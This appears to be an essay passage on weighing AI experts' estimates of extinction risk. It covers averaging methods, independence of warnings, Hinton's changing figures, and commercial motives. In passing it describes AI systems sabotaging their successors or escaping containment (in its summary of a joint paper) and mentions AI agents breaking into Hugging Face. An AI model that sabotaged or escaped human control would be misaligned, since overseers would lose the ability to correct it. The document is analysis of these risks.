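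Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent. The calculation below uses the lower end of that range, and 20 per cent for Bengio. LeCun's figure is the least certain. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* puts it below 0.01 per cent, while PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* describes his view as "less likely than an asteroid". A commenter on the LessWrong post *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* asked whether LeCun was on record as claiming even that the risk was below 0.1 per cent. In September LeCun told Axios that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The calculation uses 0.01 per cent for him, and does not adjust for the fact that the three men were not all talking about the same outcome or period.

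The plain average is

(10 + 20 + 0.01) / 3 = 10.0 per cent.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. Hinton's 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9, Bengio's 20 per cent is 1 to 4, and LeCun's 0.01 per cent is 1 to 9,999. Multiplying the three and taking the cube root gives

(1/9 × 1/4 × 1/9,999)^(1/3) = 0.0141,

which is a probability of 1.4 per cent, about a seventh of the plain average.

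The gap arises because the plain average measures distance in percentage points and the geometric mean measures it in multiples. In percentage points, LeCun's estimate is about as far below Hinton's as Bengio's is above it, so the two cancel out. In multiples, Bengio's odds are only 2.25 times Hinton's, but Hinton's are about 1,100 times LeCun's, so LeCun's estimate lowers the result far more than Bengio's raises it. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, found an even larger gap when he pooled estimates of extinction from other causes, such as asteroids and bioterrorism. The weighted arithmetic mean was 0.00539 per cent, about 15 times the weighted geometric mean.

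The plain average suits someone who thinks that one of the three figures is right but has no idea which. She gives each a one-in-three chance of being right, so her overall estimate of the risk is 10 per cent. However confident LeCun is that the risk is low, his figure gets only a third of the weight.

The argument for the geometric mean is that each figure sums up an expert's evidence, and that someone who offers odds of 1 to 9,999 is claiming to have a great deal of it. This method also gives the hearer the same answer whether she pools the experts' figures before or after they take account of new evidence. If all three men accept a discovery that triples the odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean of their odds triples too. With the plain average, she gets 25.0 per cent if she pools first and 22.6 per cent if she pools afterwards.

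| Figures pooled (per cent) | Plain average (per cent) | Geometric mean of odds, as a probability (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 0.1 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| 10, 20, 0.01 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| 10, 20, 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.65 |
| 10, 20, 0.01, 99.99 | 32.5 | 29.0 |

The geometric mean is a poor choice here because it depends heavily on how many zeros a journalist reports in LeCun's figure. If he had said exactly zero, as Huang did for 2030, the mean would be zero whatever the other estimates were. LeCun's figure would deserve that much influence if he had strong evidence for it, but he calls every guess wild, which suggests he doesn't.

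The plain average is safer, but it doesn't measure anything either. It stays at about 10 per cent whatever LeCun's estimate is, as long as that estimate is small. Both methods also depend on who is in the pool. The last row of the table adds Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher whose estimate Axios gives as 99.99 per cent. His odds exactly cancel LeCun's, so including him raises the geometric mean from 1.4 to 29 per cent.

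### What a second warning adds

Averaging also ignores how the experts formed their opinions. If three researchers each estimate the risk at 10 per cent, the average is 10 per cent whether they worked it out separately or two of them copied the third. But three independent estimates should cause much greater concern than one estimate that two others copied.

Take again the hearer who gives a 10 per cent credence to H, the hypothesis that advanced AI poses a serious danger that nobody has solved. A single warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 raised her credence in extinction from 3.1 to 7.6 per cent. Now two more researchers issue the same warning. If all three are independent, she can multiply the ratios to get 27. Her odds on H go from 1 to 9 to 27 to 9, a credence of 75 per cent, and her credence in extinction becomes

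0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.22525, or 22.5 per cent.

If the other two would have repeated whatever their colleague said, their warnings add no evidence and she should stay at 7.6 per cent. If their warnings are partly independent and each deserves a ratio of 1.5, she ends at 12.9 per cent.

Experts can be independent in this sense and still agree most of the time. Two good doctors who examine the same patient will usually reach the same diagnosis, because both are responding to the illness. What matters is whether one of them would have been likely to disagree if the other had been wrong. Goldman, whose tests for choosing between experts include agreement from other experts, expressed this as a condition on probabilities. Suppose that once X has warned, Y is just as likely to warn if H is false as if it is true:

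P(Y warns | X warns, H) = P(Y warns | X warns, not H).

Y's warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence. By this reasoning, a leader and a thousand slavish followers provide no more evidence than the leader alone.

The philosopher David Coady replied that followers can add evidence by choosing well whom to follow. If Y is a good judge of researchers and would not have repeated a crank's warning, then Y's trust in X is a reason to think X reliable. Lackey made a related point about experts who depend on others without following them blindly. Someone who relies on a colleague but watches for signs of error has in effect checked the colleague's work. Neither reply shows that slavish followers add evidence, but few scientists are like that. In the cases Coady and Lackey describe, Y would be less likely to repeat a false warning than a true one, so Goldman's condition does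 not hold and Y's warning adds some evidence.

Bengio seems to be one of Lackey's careful believers. He said in 2023 that he had spent weeks asking people to convince him that he need not worry, and that nobody had succeeded. His warning is therefore stronger evidence than if he were only repeating Hinton's, though probably weaker than if the two had not worked in the same field for decades.

It is harder to treat the staff of a single company as independent sources. Chivers writes that much of Anthropic's intellectual foundation comes from the rationalists, a community that was warning of AI catastrophe long before the company existed. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, who all raised the alarm in the same week, had worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments. Those arguments may be excellent, but someone who multiplies a separate likelihood ratio for each of the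 three warnings counts the shared arguments three times.

Specific numbers spread even more easily than warnings. Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, has a published estimate of 10 to 90 per cent. If Anyone Builds It quotes the exchange that produced this estimate, in which the interviewer offered the range as his own guess and Leike answered, "That's probably the range I would give too."

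In September 2026, two days after Hubinger had put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, a BBC interviewer asked Hinton whether it was that high. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes his reply: "Nobody knows how to estimate it", but 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". The summary at the top of 董's article nevertheless states that Hinton believes the chance is above 10 per cent. A reader might conclude that two leading researchers had reached the same number independently, when Hinton had only been responding to a figure Hubinger had already proposed.

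### Hinton's two figures

Hinton also said, in a 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 per cent. He did not normally say so because other people thought it was lower, and his usual range of 10 to 20 per cent was plausible once he had allowed for the opinions of everybody he knew. The higher figure is his *own impression*, meaning what he would believe from the direct evidence alone. The lower one is his credence after adjusting for what others think, which is roughly what the equal weight view recommends.

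LeCun is presumably one of the people Hinton knows, having once worked in his group. If so, LeCun's scepticism has already lowered Hinton's figure, and anyone who averages that figure with LeCun's counts LeCun twice. Pooling the experts' own impressions, before any adjustment for other people's views, avoids this. Using 50 per cent for Hinton raises the plain average of the three laureates' figures from 10 to 23.3 per cent, and the geometric mean of the odds from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. Both would be a little higher, since Hinton said "more than" 50. This assumes that Bengio's and LeCun's figures are also their own impressions, and Bengio's may well not be.

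Hinton's real estimate of the risk is 10 to 20 per cent, which he reached after considering everything he knows, including that able colleagues disagree with him. Someone who wants to defer to him alone should use that figure. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the higher figure, 50 per cent, without his reason for not using it.

If every expert adjusted their estimate as Hinton did and published only the result, their agreement would be very weak evidence that the estimate was right. Suppose two researchers' own impressions of the risk are 50 and 10 per cent, and both move to 30 after talking it over. A newspaper then reports that two experts put the risk at 30 per cent. Each seems to confirm the other's estimate, but neither would have reached 30 from their own reading of the evidence.

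### Whether disagreement is a bad sign

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the split among experts is worrying in itself. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that so much disagreement about how a machine will behave is a sign of an immature field. It claims that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. AI companies can make their systems more powerful without understanding them, because they grow them by training. This removes the usual reason to find immaturity reassuring, which is that physicists who are still arguing about the basic properties of matter cannot build a nuclear weapon. If physicists could grow bombs in the same way, and still disagreed about how they worked as the explosions got bigger, their disagreement would not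 reassure anyone.

Disagreement among eminent experts is not reassuring, and the history of physics supports this argument more than its proponents allow. Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" only 12 years before Hiroshima. Even in a field that had to understand its bombs to build them, a dispute between eminent scientists was a poor sign that the danger was far off.

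Their comparison with the Manhattan Project is less fair. They imagine scientists agreeing about what a nuclear war would do if it happened, whereas Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether people will build a certain kind of machine, how it would behave and whether anyone could stop it. Scientists in 1945 might have disagreed just as widely if asked for the probability that a nuclear war would break out and kill everyone.

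The field's immaturity weakens its experts' warnings as well as their reassurances. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that adding a percentage only makes a guess look mathematical. In terms of Bayes' rule, an expert's statement in an immature field has a likelihood ratio closer to 1, whichever side the expert is on. The hearer who began at 3.1 per cent should therefore stay nearer to that figure.

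Ignorance is a bigger problem for people with extreme estimates. An expert would need to know a great deal to justify odds of 9,999 to 1 in either direction, and nobody in an immature field knows that much. A sceptic can reply that any prediction of the end of the world should start from very low odds, and that this requires no special knowledge of AI. That may be true, but in that case the low odds don't depend on LeCun's expertise.

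Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement does not establish their thesis, and tell readers to evaluate the arguments themselves. A reader who cannot do that should give little weight to the two-to-one split among the laureates, because it would become unanimous or reverse if one of them changed his mind.

Laypeople can rely on expert agreement more confidently when the experts have varied evidence and their predictions can be tested, as in climate science. The overwhelming majority of climate scientists accept that human activity is warming the planet. They are not independent, since they read the same journals and use the same data, but their evidence comes from many separate sources. Thermometers, satellites and ice cores would not all go wrong in the same way. Scientists also predicted the warming before much of it happened, so later measurements could test their predictions. AI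 researchers do not have such varied evidence about extinction, or a similar way to test their predictions.

Climate scientists agree on the cause of the warming, but not on the probability that climate change will destroy civilisation, which is closer to the question people ask Hinton. Their agreement also took decades to form. Bengio has said that people had decades to respond to climate change but may not have that long with AI. If so, laypeople will have to decide what to believe while the experts are still divided.

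## What the prominent figures have said, and on what basis

While experts disagree, a layperson who wants to weigh them against one another has to start with what each has claimed. The table covers nine people whom journalists often quote on the subject, most of whom have appeared already. The new names are Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI; Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk, who owns the company that makes the Grok models.

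| Speaker | Date | Outcome | By when | Figure | Basis the speaker gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10 per cent is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Nothing like this has happened before, and nobody knows how to estimate it |
| Bengio | July 2023 | It "turns out catastrophic" | No date | About 20 per cent | Several separate probabilities |
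| LeCun | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | No date | Below 0.01 per cent | Less likely than an asteroid doing so |
| Ng | June 2023 | Extinction | No date | None | Cannot see how it would happen |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25 per cent | None reported |
| Altman | October 2025 | "Doom" | No date | Above zero | None reported; "big enough to take seriously" |
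| Hassabis | February 2024 | "Doom" | No date | Above zero | None reported; "worth researching really carefully" |
| Musk | Not reported | Not specified | No date | Up to 20 per cent | None reported |
| Huang | September 2026 | The end of the world | 2030 | 0 per cent | Predictions of doom are not scientific |

Hinton gave his answer in an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight*, which NDTV reported. Huang spoke to CBS News, and the Hindustan Times article *‘0 per cent chance’* quotes him. The figures for Amodei and Musk are from Axios. Ng gave his view in his open letter *Existential Risk?* (2023).

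Ranking these people by the size of their figures, from Amodei at the top to Huang at the bottom, reveals very little because the figures cover different outcomes and periods. Things could go "really, really badly", as Amodei put it, without anyone dying, and Huang's zero covers only about four years, so they could both be right. Bengio's "catastrophic" also leaves room for survivors, so even his 20 per cent does not strictly contradict LeCun's 0.01 per cent. Among the six who gave a number, only Hinton and LeCun plainly disagree. Both were talking about the death of everyone, and LeCun set no time limit, so his figure has to include the decade that Hinton's covers.

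The oldest and newest statements are also more than three years apart. Bengio gave his figure when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and according to Axios, AI has changed dramatically in the past year alone. Anyone who adopts his figure today is relying on an estimate he made before seeing the systems that now worry people.

Bengio's estimate has an advantage over the others because he explained how he reached it. He told Australia's ABC News that his inputs included a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a more than 50 per cent chance that AI or people using it would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. These multiply to more than 25 per cent, but his estimate was 20 per cent, so he must have allowed for something else, perhaps the chance that such an attack would fail. A reader can replace one input and keep the rest. If she thinks human-level AI is 90 per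 cent likely within a decade, and that there would be no catastrophe without it, the estimate becomes 0.20 × 0.9 / 0.5, or 36 per cent.

### Hinton's figure from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, just after he left Google, Hinton said that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023), but he gave no numerical estimate of the risk. By June 2024 he usually put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, though his own impression was that it was more than 50 per cent.

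Since then he has kept to almost the same range but applied it to different events and periods. Late in 2024, BBC Radio 4 asked him whether he had revised his estimate, and he said not really. The Greek newspaper Eleftheros Typos reported it as an estimate of catastrophic consequences for humanity, which its headline put 30 years away. In April 2025 he told CBS that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems would "take over", gave no date, and called the figure a "wild guess" (Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Digital Watch's summary of a session that July, gives his estimate as 20 per cent for catastrophic harm within 20 years. By October, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) was reporting it as 10 to 20 per cent for extinction within three decades. He again spoke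 of AI taking over when he spoke to CNN in December, according to a transcript published by Sozai. Then on *Newsnight* he accepted 10 per cent for extinction within a decade.

These figures are hard to reconcile if he meant them precisely. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade would mean 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, over three decades, which is well above the top of his range. He could answer that the risk varies because the danger comes when machines overtake people. The Israeli news site Srugim reports that he used to expect this to take decades and now thinks it could happen in less than one, so most of the risk might fall within the next ten years. But a simpler explanation is that he never calculated the figure, as he says himself. He has described his estimate as a gut feeling. In August 2026, Scribner reports, he again called such estimates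 a "wild guess" on CNN and said there was not enough evidence to work out precise probabilities.

Hinton told the *Guardian* that October that he was conveying "a really serious possibility", not predicting the end of humanity. Common Dreams quotes his comparison with a bus, which someone would not board after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. In Infobae's report of the same interview, he added that we do not know how serious the risk is, only that it is serious.

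The comparison would work as well with a smaller number, because nobody would board a bus with a 1 per cent chance of crashing either. If the figure is only meant to convey seriousness, a listener has no reason to believe 10 per cent rather than 1. But Hinton does care about the difference, and said on *Newsnight* that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 per cent. In the CBS interview he had said that the chance of a takeover was very likely more than 1 per cent and less than 99, and that pretty much all the experts could agree on that. LeCun evidently disagrees, but Hinton has been fairly consistent about the lower limit. Someone who wants to defer to Hinton would be closer to his opinion believing "probably more than 1 per cent" than "10 per cent".

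His argument for that lower limit is weak on its own. He says that nobody has ever created beings that might soon be smarter than their makers, so nobody can know what will happen. That is a reason not to be sure of survival, but not a reason to set the limit at 1 per cent rather than 0.1 or 5.

In another *Guardian* interview, reported in 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) in early November, Hinton said that he does not consider himself a doomer and that AI's "Chernobyl" might come this year or next. He meant something like a worldwide power cut caused by an AI attack, or a hack that brought down the global payment system for a week. He hedged this forecast too, but anyone can check it at the end of 2027.

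### The reasons behind the statements

Hinton's case for worrying starts from the claim that machines will become much more intelligent than people. He argues that identical copies of a program can pool what they learn, which is a technical point from his own field and probably the best reason to listen to him. Even so, when he made the claim about intelligence in 2026, he added "that's my guess" (Fortune (2026)).

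He then argues that people could not control such machines by force or cunning. He told TMTPost that once AI is smarter than us "it won't need us anymore". He has compared humanity's position to that of a three-year-old among adults and, according to Srugim, to that of chickens among people. His proposed remedy relies on an exception to these analogies. A baby gets what it needs from a far more intelligent mother because she cares about it, and he hopes engineers can build AI systems that care about people in a similar way.

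The case therefore depends on what aims the machines would have. Asked on *Newsnight* how AI could kill everyone, Hinton mentioned biological and computer viruses, devastating cyberattacks, and chaos caused "just by talking to people". He said it could get rid of us in countless other ways "if it wanted to", and that the task was to design it so that it wouldn't. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, which is a good reason for concern but doesn't show that a machine would have murderous aims. A person's estimate of the risk will largely depend on how likely they think such aims are in a machine whose aims we can't guarantee. Hinton does have some newer evidence. He told the *Guardian* that behaviour people dismissed as science fiction a few years ago, such as agents learning to communicate with one another, has already happened.

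Ng objects that he cannot see how AI could lead to human extinction. His letter lists risks he does recognise, including bias, lost jobs and concentrated power, and sets them against benefits such as better healthcare and safer cars. He also says that people have often panicked about new technology, citing a fear that lifts would cause brain fever. That history is a reason to start with a low credence in such warnings, but it is less useful for judging this one because, as he acknowledges, prominent scientists support it.

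Ng's difficulty in seeing a path to extinction is evidence too, because he knows the technology well and would be more likely to see an obvious one. But he may not have looked very hard when he wrote the letter, a week after Hinton and Bengio had signed a public warning. He said that his high regard for some of the people who were worried obliged him to keep an open mind, and he planned to interview people who might explain the risk to him. Ng could assess the arguments himself, so he treated the signatories' reputation as a reason to find out what they knew rather than adjusting his estimate to match theirs.

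LeCun's best-known technical argument is that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). If he is right, the danger is further off than Hinton thinks. But the argument covers only one way of building AI, and someone may find another. To justify putting the risk below 0.01 per cent with no time limit, LeCun also needs to show that people could control whatever replaces language models, and his expertise on the limits of current systems cannot establish that.

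After giving his estimate of 25 per cent, Amodei gave a reason for concern in a September 2026 essay quoted by Hindustan Times. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He thought that this, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control such systems. The passage explains why he wants companies to slow down, but a reader could not derive the 25 per cent from it.

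### What a signature commits someone to

Ng wrote his letter in response to the May 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement, and Hinton, Bengio and Altman signed it. It is a single sentence, with no probability, date or argument.

Someone could have signed that sentence sincerely whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent or 50 per cent. A 0.1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, which would be enough for many people to call it a priority. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war does not imply a high probability either, because governments treat both as priorities without assuming that they would kill everyone.

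The signatures show that these people thought the risk serious enough to put their names to it in public, and the word "extinction" makes the outcome clearer than most talk of doom does. Altman's signature is useful evidence because he has given no figure. Hinton's adds almost nothing to the estimate he has given, since anyone who puts the risk at 10 per cent would be expected to sign. Treating his signature and his interviews as separate evidence would count his opinion twice.

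### The joint paper of September 2026

More than three years later, Hinton and Bengio co-authored a detailed argument, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors also include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. They examine whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Better systems would act as a larger and faster research workforce, which would then produce even better systems.

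This might not happen if improvements become harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a number, *r*, for the period after AI has taken over all of the research. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* is above 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

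They acknowledge many possible obstacles. The data behind *r* are limited. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and the little evidence available suggests that better software alone could not produce such an explosion if those tests need proportionally more power as the largest AI systems grow. Nobody has established whether they do. The authors also consider shortages of training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months however clever the researchers are.

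Extinction comes up near the end of this reasoning. As people do less of the research, they could lose the chance and the skill to notice problems, and AI systems with the wrong aims could sabotage their successors or escape containment. The authors write that such a loss of control could lead to a range of catastrophes, with humanity's marginalisation or extinction "at the extreme". They give no probability for that outcome and say much less about how it would happen than about how fast AI might improve, so Ng could still reasonably ask how AI would cause extinction.

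A layperson can nevertheless do more with this argument than with a gut feeling of 10 per cent, which contains no specific claim to check. She cannot work out whether computing power will be the bottleneck, but she can see that the argument depends heavily on the answer, ask other experts about it and notice when new evidence arrives.

She should be careful about how much the names on the paper add to its credibility. Like the physicists in Hardwig's example, the co-authors probably relied on one another for parts outside their own fields. Hinton's reputation in neural networks is a weak reason to trust an estimate of *r*, which depends on how research effort turns into progress. A text that 22 people all accept is also likely to be milder than what the most worried of them would have written alone, so its caution does not show that Hinton or Bengio has become less alarmed.

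## Interests, selection and conduct

Many of the people who warn that AI could kill everyone, and many of those who say it won't, make their living from AI. A layperson who can't follow their arguments can still ask what each of them would have said if the danger were small.

### How a motive changes the worth of a warning

A motive matters because it changes the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, an honest researcher had a 60 per cent chance of warning if the danger was real and a 20 per cent chance if it wasn't, a ratio of 3. Suppose she now thinks it equally likely that the speaker is a salesman who would warn in any case. The ratio falls to

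(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33.

Her credence in extinction then rises from 3.1 to 4.0 per cent, whereas an honest speaker would have raised it to 7.6. If she were certain that he was a salesman, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and her credence should stay at 3.1. It should not fall below that, because a warning he would give whether or not AI is safe is no evidence that it is safe.

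A warning can be stronger evidence when the speaker has to make a sacrifice to give it. If researchers had to resign in order to warn, fewer would do it, and the half-convinced would be more likely to stay silent than the convinced. Suppose the chance of a warning falls from 60 to 30 per cent if the danger is real, and from 20 to 5 per cent if it isn't. The ratio between the two chances doubles from 3 to 6, and the hearer's probability that the danger is real becomes 12.1 per cent. But this assumes that people are usually less convinced of a danger when it isn't real. If mistaken people are just as convinced as those who are right, having to resign deters both equally and the ratio stays at 3.

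### Whether the laboratories' warnings are marketing

Andrew Ng has made the fullest case that the companies' warnings are a sales technique. In 2023, Business Insider reported, he accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open-source models. At a conference in New Delhi, reported in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he said that such warnings are also good publicity, and that investors who hear that a product could wipe out humanity may conclude that it is very powerful. Ng also thinks businesses have an incentive to blame a "rogue AI" for damage that is their own fault.

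The investor Steve Eisman, who profited from the 2008 financial crisis, argued that AI companies have nothing to protect them from competitors and are trying to manufacture a crisis that will bring in regulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

In January 2026 Jensen Huang called the intentions of chief executives who ask for regulation "deeply conflicted" (TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*). On 10 September he said that the industry was about to launch cybersecurity products, and asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" (Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026)). Later that month he told CBS that the companies were asking for relief from existing laws rather than for more laws. In the same interview, he admitted that he did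 not know their motives, but inferred that they must have some ulterior reason because the warnings made no sense to him (Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026)). That inference works only if he has already ruled out the possibility that they believe what they say.

The marketing hypothesis explains why a company would call its product powerful, but it is much worse at explaining why Evan Hubinger would say publicly that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Few buyers want to hear that the maker may not be able to control the product. If such warnings were effective marketing, the heads of larger technology companies would also have reason to give them, but they have mostly avoided doing so. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos called it overhyped two years later. Eisman could answer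 that the tactic suits young companies that need attention and protection, and that Anthropic has built its reputation on being more careful than its competitors.

A better test is whether executives are calmer in private, as they should be if the fear is for show. Jacob Coxon reported the opposite, writing that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press and that he had heard the same people "express fear privately" (International Business Times). This is one man's account, and he was accusing both companies of irresponsibility at the time, but he was in a position to hear what executives said in private.

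Another test is to look at what people said before they had a commercial interest in AI. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, when OpenAI was a large business, he said he did not think we would all go extinct. In July 2026 he was warning again, telling reporters about the "need to pace" AI development. Altman may have had good reasons for changing his mind each time. But an outsider cannot rule out that he was saying what suited him, so his more recent statements deserve less weight than the one from 2015. The 2015 statement is also open to suspicion, because he was about to recruit people to a company that presented itself as the safe way to build such machines.

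Ng's charge about free models is harder to settle. In July 2026 Anthropic stated that it had never advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. But according to Willison (2026), the company called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a cheap model on the output of an expensive one. A crackdown might keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, and it would protect Anthropic's investment. An outsider can't tell from the policy alone which of these two aims motivated the company.

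Such warnings are now politically risky in the United States. In September 2026 Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", and Hinton says many companies are very scared of alienating him. A chief executive who warned that month was contradicting a president with power over his business, whereas one who warned in 2023 was speaking to governments already looking for ways to regulate AI. The later warnings are therefore somewhat better evidence that the speaker believes them.

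Ng is right that the companies have a motive, but that motive cannot explain everything their staff have said in public and in private. A listener could reasonably treat the head of a laboratory like the speaker in the example who has a 50% chance of being a salesman, and move their own estimate of the risk slightly towards the laboratory head's.

According to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, Hinton told the *Guardian* that Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg understand the risks but would rather make money. If he is right, the desire for money can explain why they build the technology but not why they would warn about it. They would be bad people to trust with it, but any warnings they give would be sincere.

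### Huang's chips and Hinton's reputation

Hinton has questioned Huang's motives in turn. He told NDTV that people who see no chance of harm have "a large financial interest in not slowing down" AI, and that Huang obviously wants to sell more chips (NDTV Profit). Huang's position is less extreme than Hinton implies, since Huang calls safety "paramount" and accepts that some concerns about it are legitimate. But Hinton's point about money is fair. Someone in Huang's position would be likely to deny the danger whether or not it existed, so his estimate of zero per cent has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk in either direction.

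Huang has a commercial interest in AI security as well as in speed. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, points out that a shift towards defending against rogue AI agents would also increase demand for chips. On 28 September, less than three weeks after Huang accused the industry of creating a problem in order to sell the cure, Nvidia launched its own security platform. A company vice-president told journalists that the platform could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July. Anyone who dismisses other companies' security warnings for the reason Huang gave has to dismiss that claim too. It would be better to ask someone independent whether the product works.

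When Ng made his accusation in 2023, Hinton replied that it did not fit with his having left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat (SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023)). This is a good defence of Hinton himself, since an employee who was spreading fear to help Google would have had no need to leave. But it does not clear the executives who stayed in their jobs, and they were the people Ng was accusing.

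He probably gave up less by leaving than a younger man would have, because he was 75 and already famous after a long career. His warnings have also brought him much attention, including interviews around the world and a documentary. A sceptic might add that by saying his invention could end the world, he is also claiming that it is extraordinarily important.

A desire for attention is a poor explanation of why Hinton began warning about AI. He could have had plenty of attention by celebrating AI, without telling journalists that humanity might have been better off without the technology he spent his career developing. But attention could help explain why he has continued, because after three years as the most prominent person warning about AI, he would find it embarrassing to announce that the risk was negligible. His first warning in 2023 is therefore better evidence than his latest interview,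 in which almost anyone would expect him to repeat roughly what he had said before.

### Who chooses to study the danger

Safety researchers also have a financial interest, because they would find it harder to raise money if nobody thought AI dangerous. Their colleagues who build AI have the opposite interest, and anyone with the skills for both jobs could probably earn more by building. Financial motives can therefore be cited against either group. Self-selection is a bigger problem, and it can distort opinion in a field even when everyone in it is honest.

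Suppose 1,000 people learn machine learning. Before any of them has studied the danger, 100 put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent and the other 900 put it at 1 per cent, so the average is 2.9 per cent. Half of the worried people go into safety research, along with 2 per cent of the rest, which makes 50 and 18 people. A journalist who then asks the safety researchers for their estimates will get an average of

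(50 × 20 + 18 × 1) / 68 = 15.0 per cent,

while everyone else in the group averages 2.0. The specialists appear to have discovered that the danger is seven times greater than other people think, but nobody in the example has discovered anything. They only chose different jobs. A reader who took 15 per cent as the verdict of those who had studied the question would be badly misled. So would one who took 2 per cent from the builders, because many of the worried people have left that group.

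Safety researchers learn things once they start work, and some choose the field because of what they already know, so selection does not prove them wrong. It does make the views of people who changed their minds more informative than the views of people who were always worried. Hinton and Bengio spent decades building neural networks before they became alarmed, so they cannot have chosen the field out of fear of extinction. A safety researcher who studied the problem for ten years and stopped worrying would be just as informative, but newspapers would be less likely to report it, so the public may hear mostly about researchers who became worried.

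Companies select their staff too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and have always emphasised safety, so worried people have had a reason to work there. Samuel Marks has said that its more senior employees are more concerned. This may be because they know something frightening, as people often infer, but the senior people at a young company are often those who joined first, and they may have joined because they were already worried.

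Coxon, who worked at both companies, gave some support to this less dramatic explanation. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, whereas at Anthropic the stakes were well understood. The two companies build similar systems, so if private knowledge of those systems were the main cause of the fear, their employees would probably be about equally afraid. Coxon thinks Anthropic's staff have thought harder about the stakes, but an outsider can't easily tell whether that explains the difference or whether the two companies attracted different applicants.

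### What the employees risked

Coxon gave up more than most researchers who have resigned over safety. Axios notes that the others left after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. Coxon left before his had. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but they give little reason for suspicion, because a public panic about AI would be more likely to lower their value than to raise it. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that he worried about what such pressure would lead to. Someone inventing grievances would probably have claimed more. His statement also means that his resignation is evidence of how strongly he fears the future rather than of any misconduct he witnessed.

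*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter that Ezra Klein put to Huang, appeared on 28 July 2026. It had far more signatures, but signing it required much less sacrifice from each person. The signatories wrote that AI research might soon become automated, with a "real risk" that progress would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for deliberately pacing such development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be used if a slowdown ever became necessary. The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown or mention extinction.

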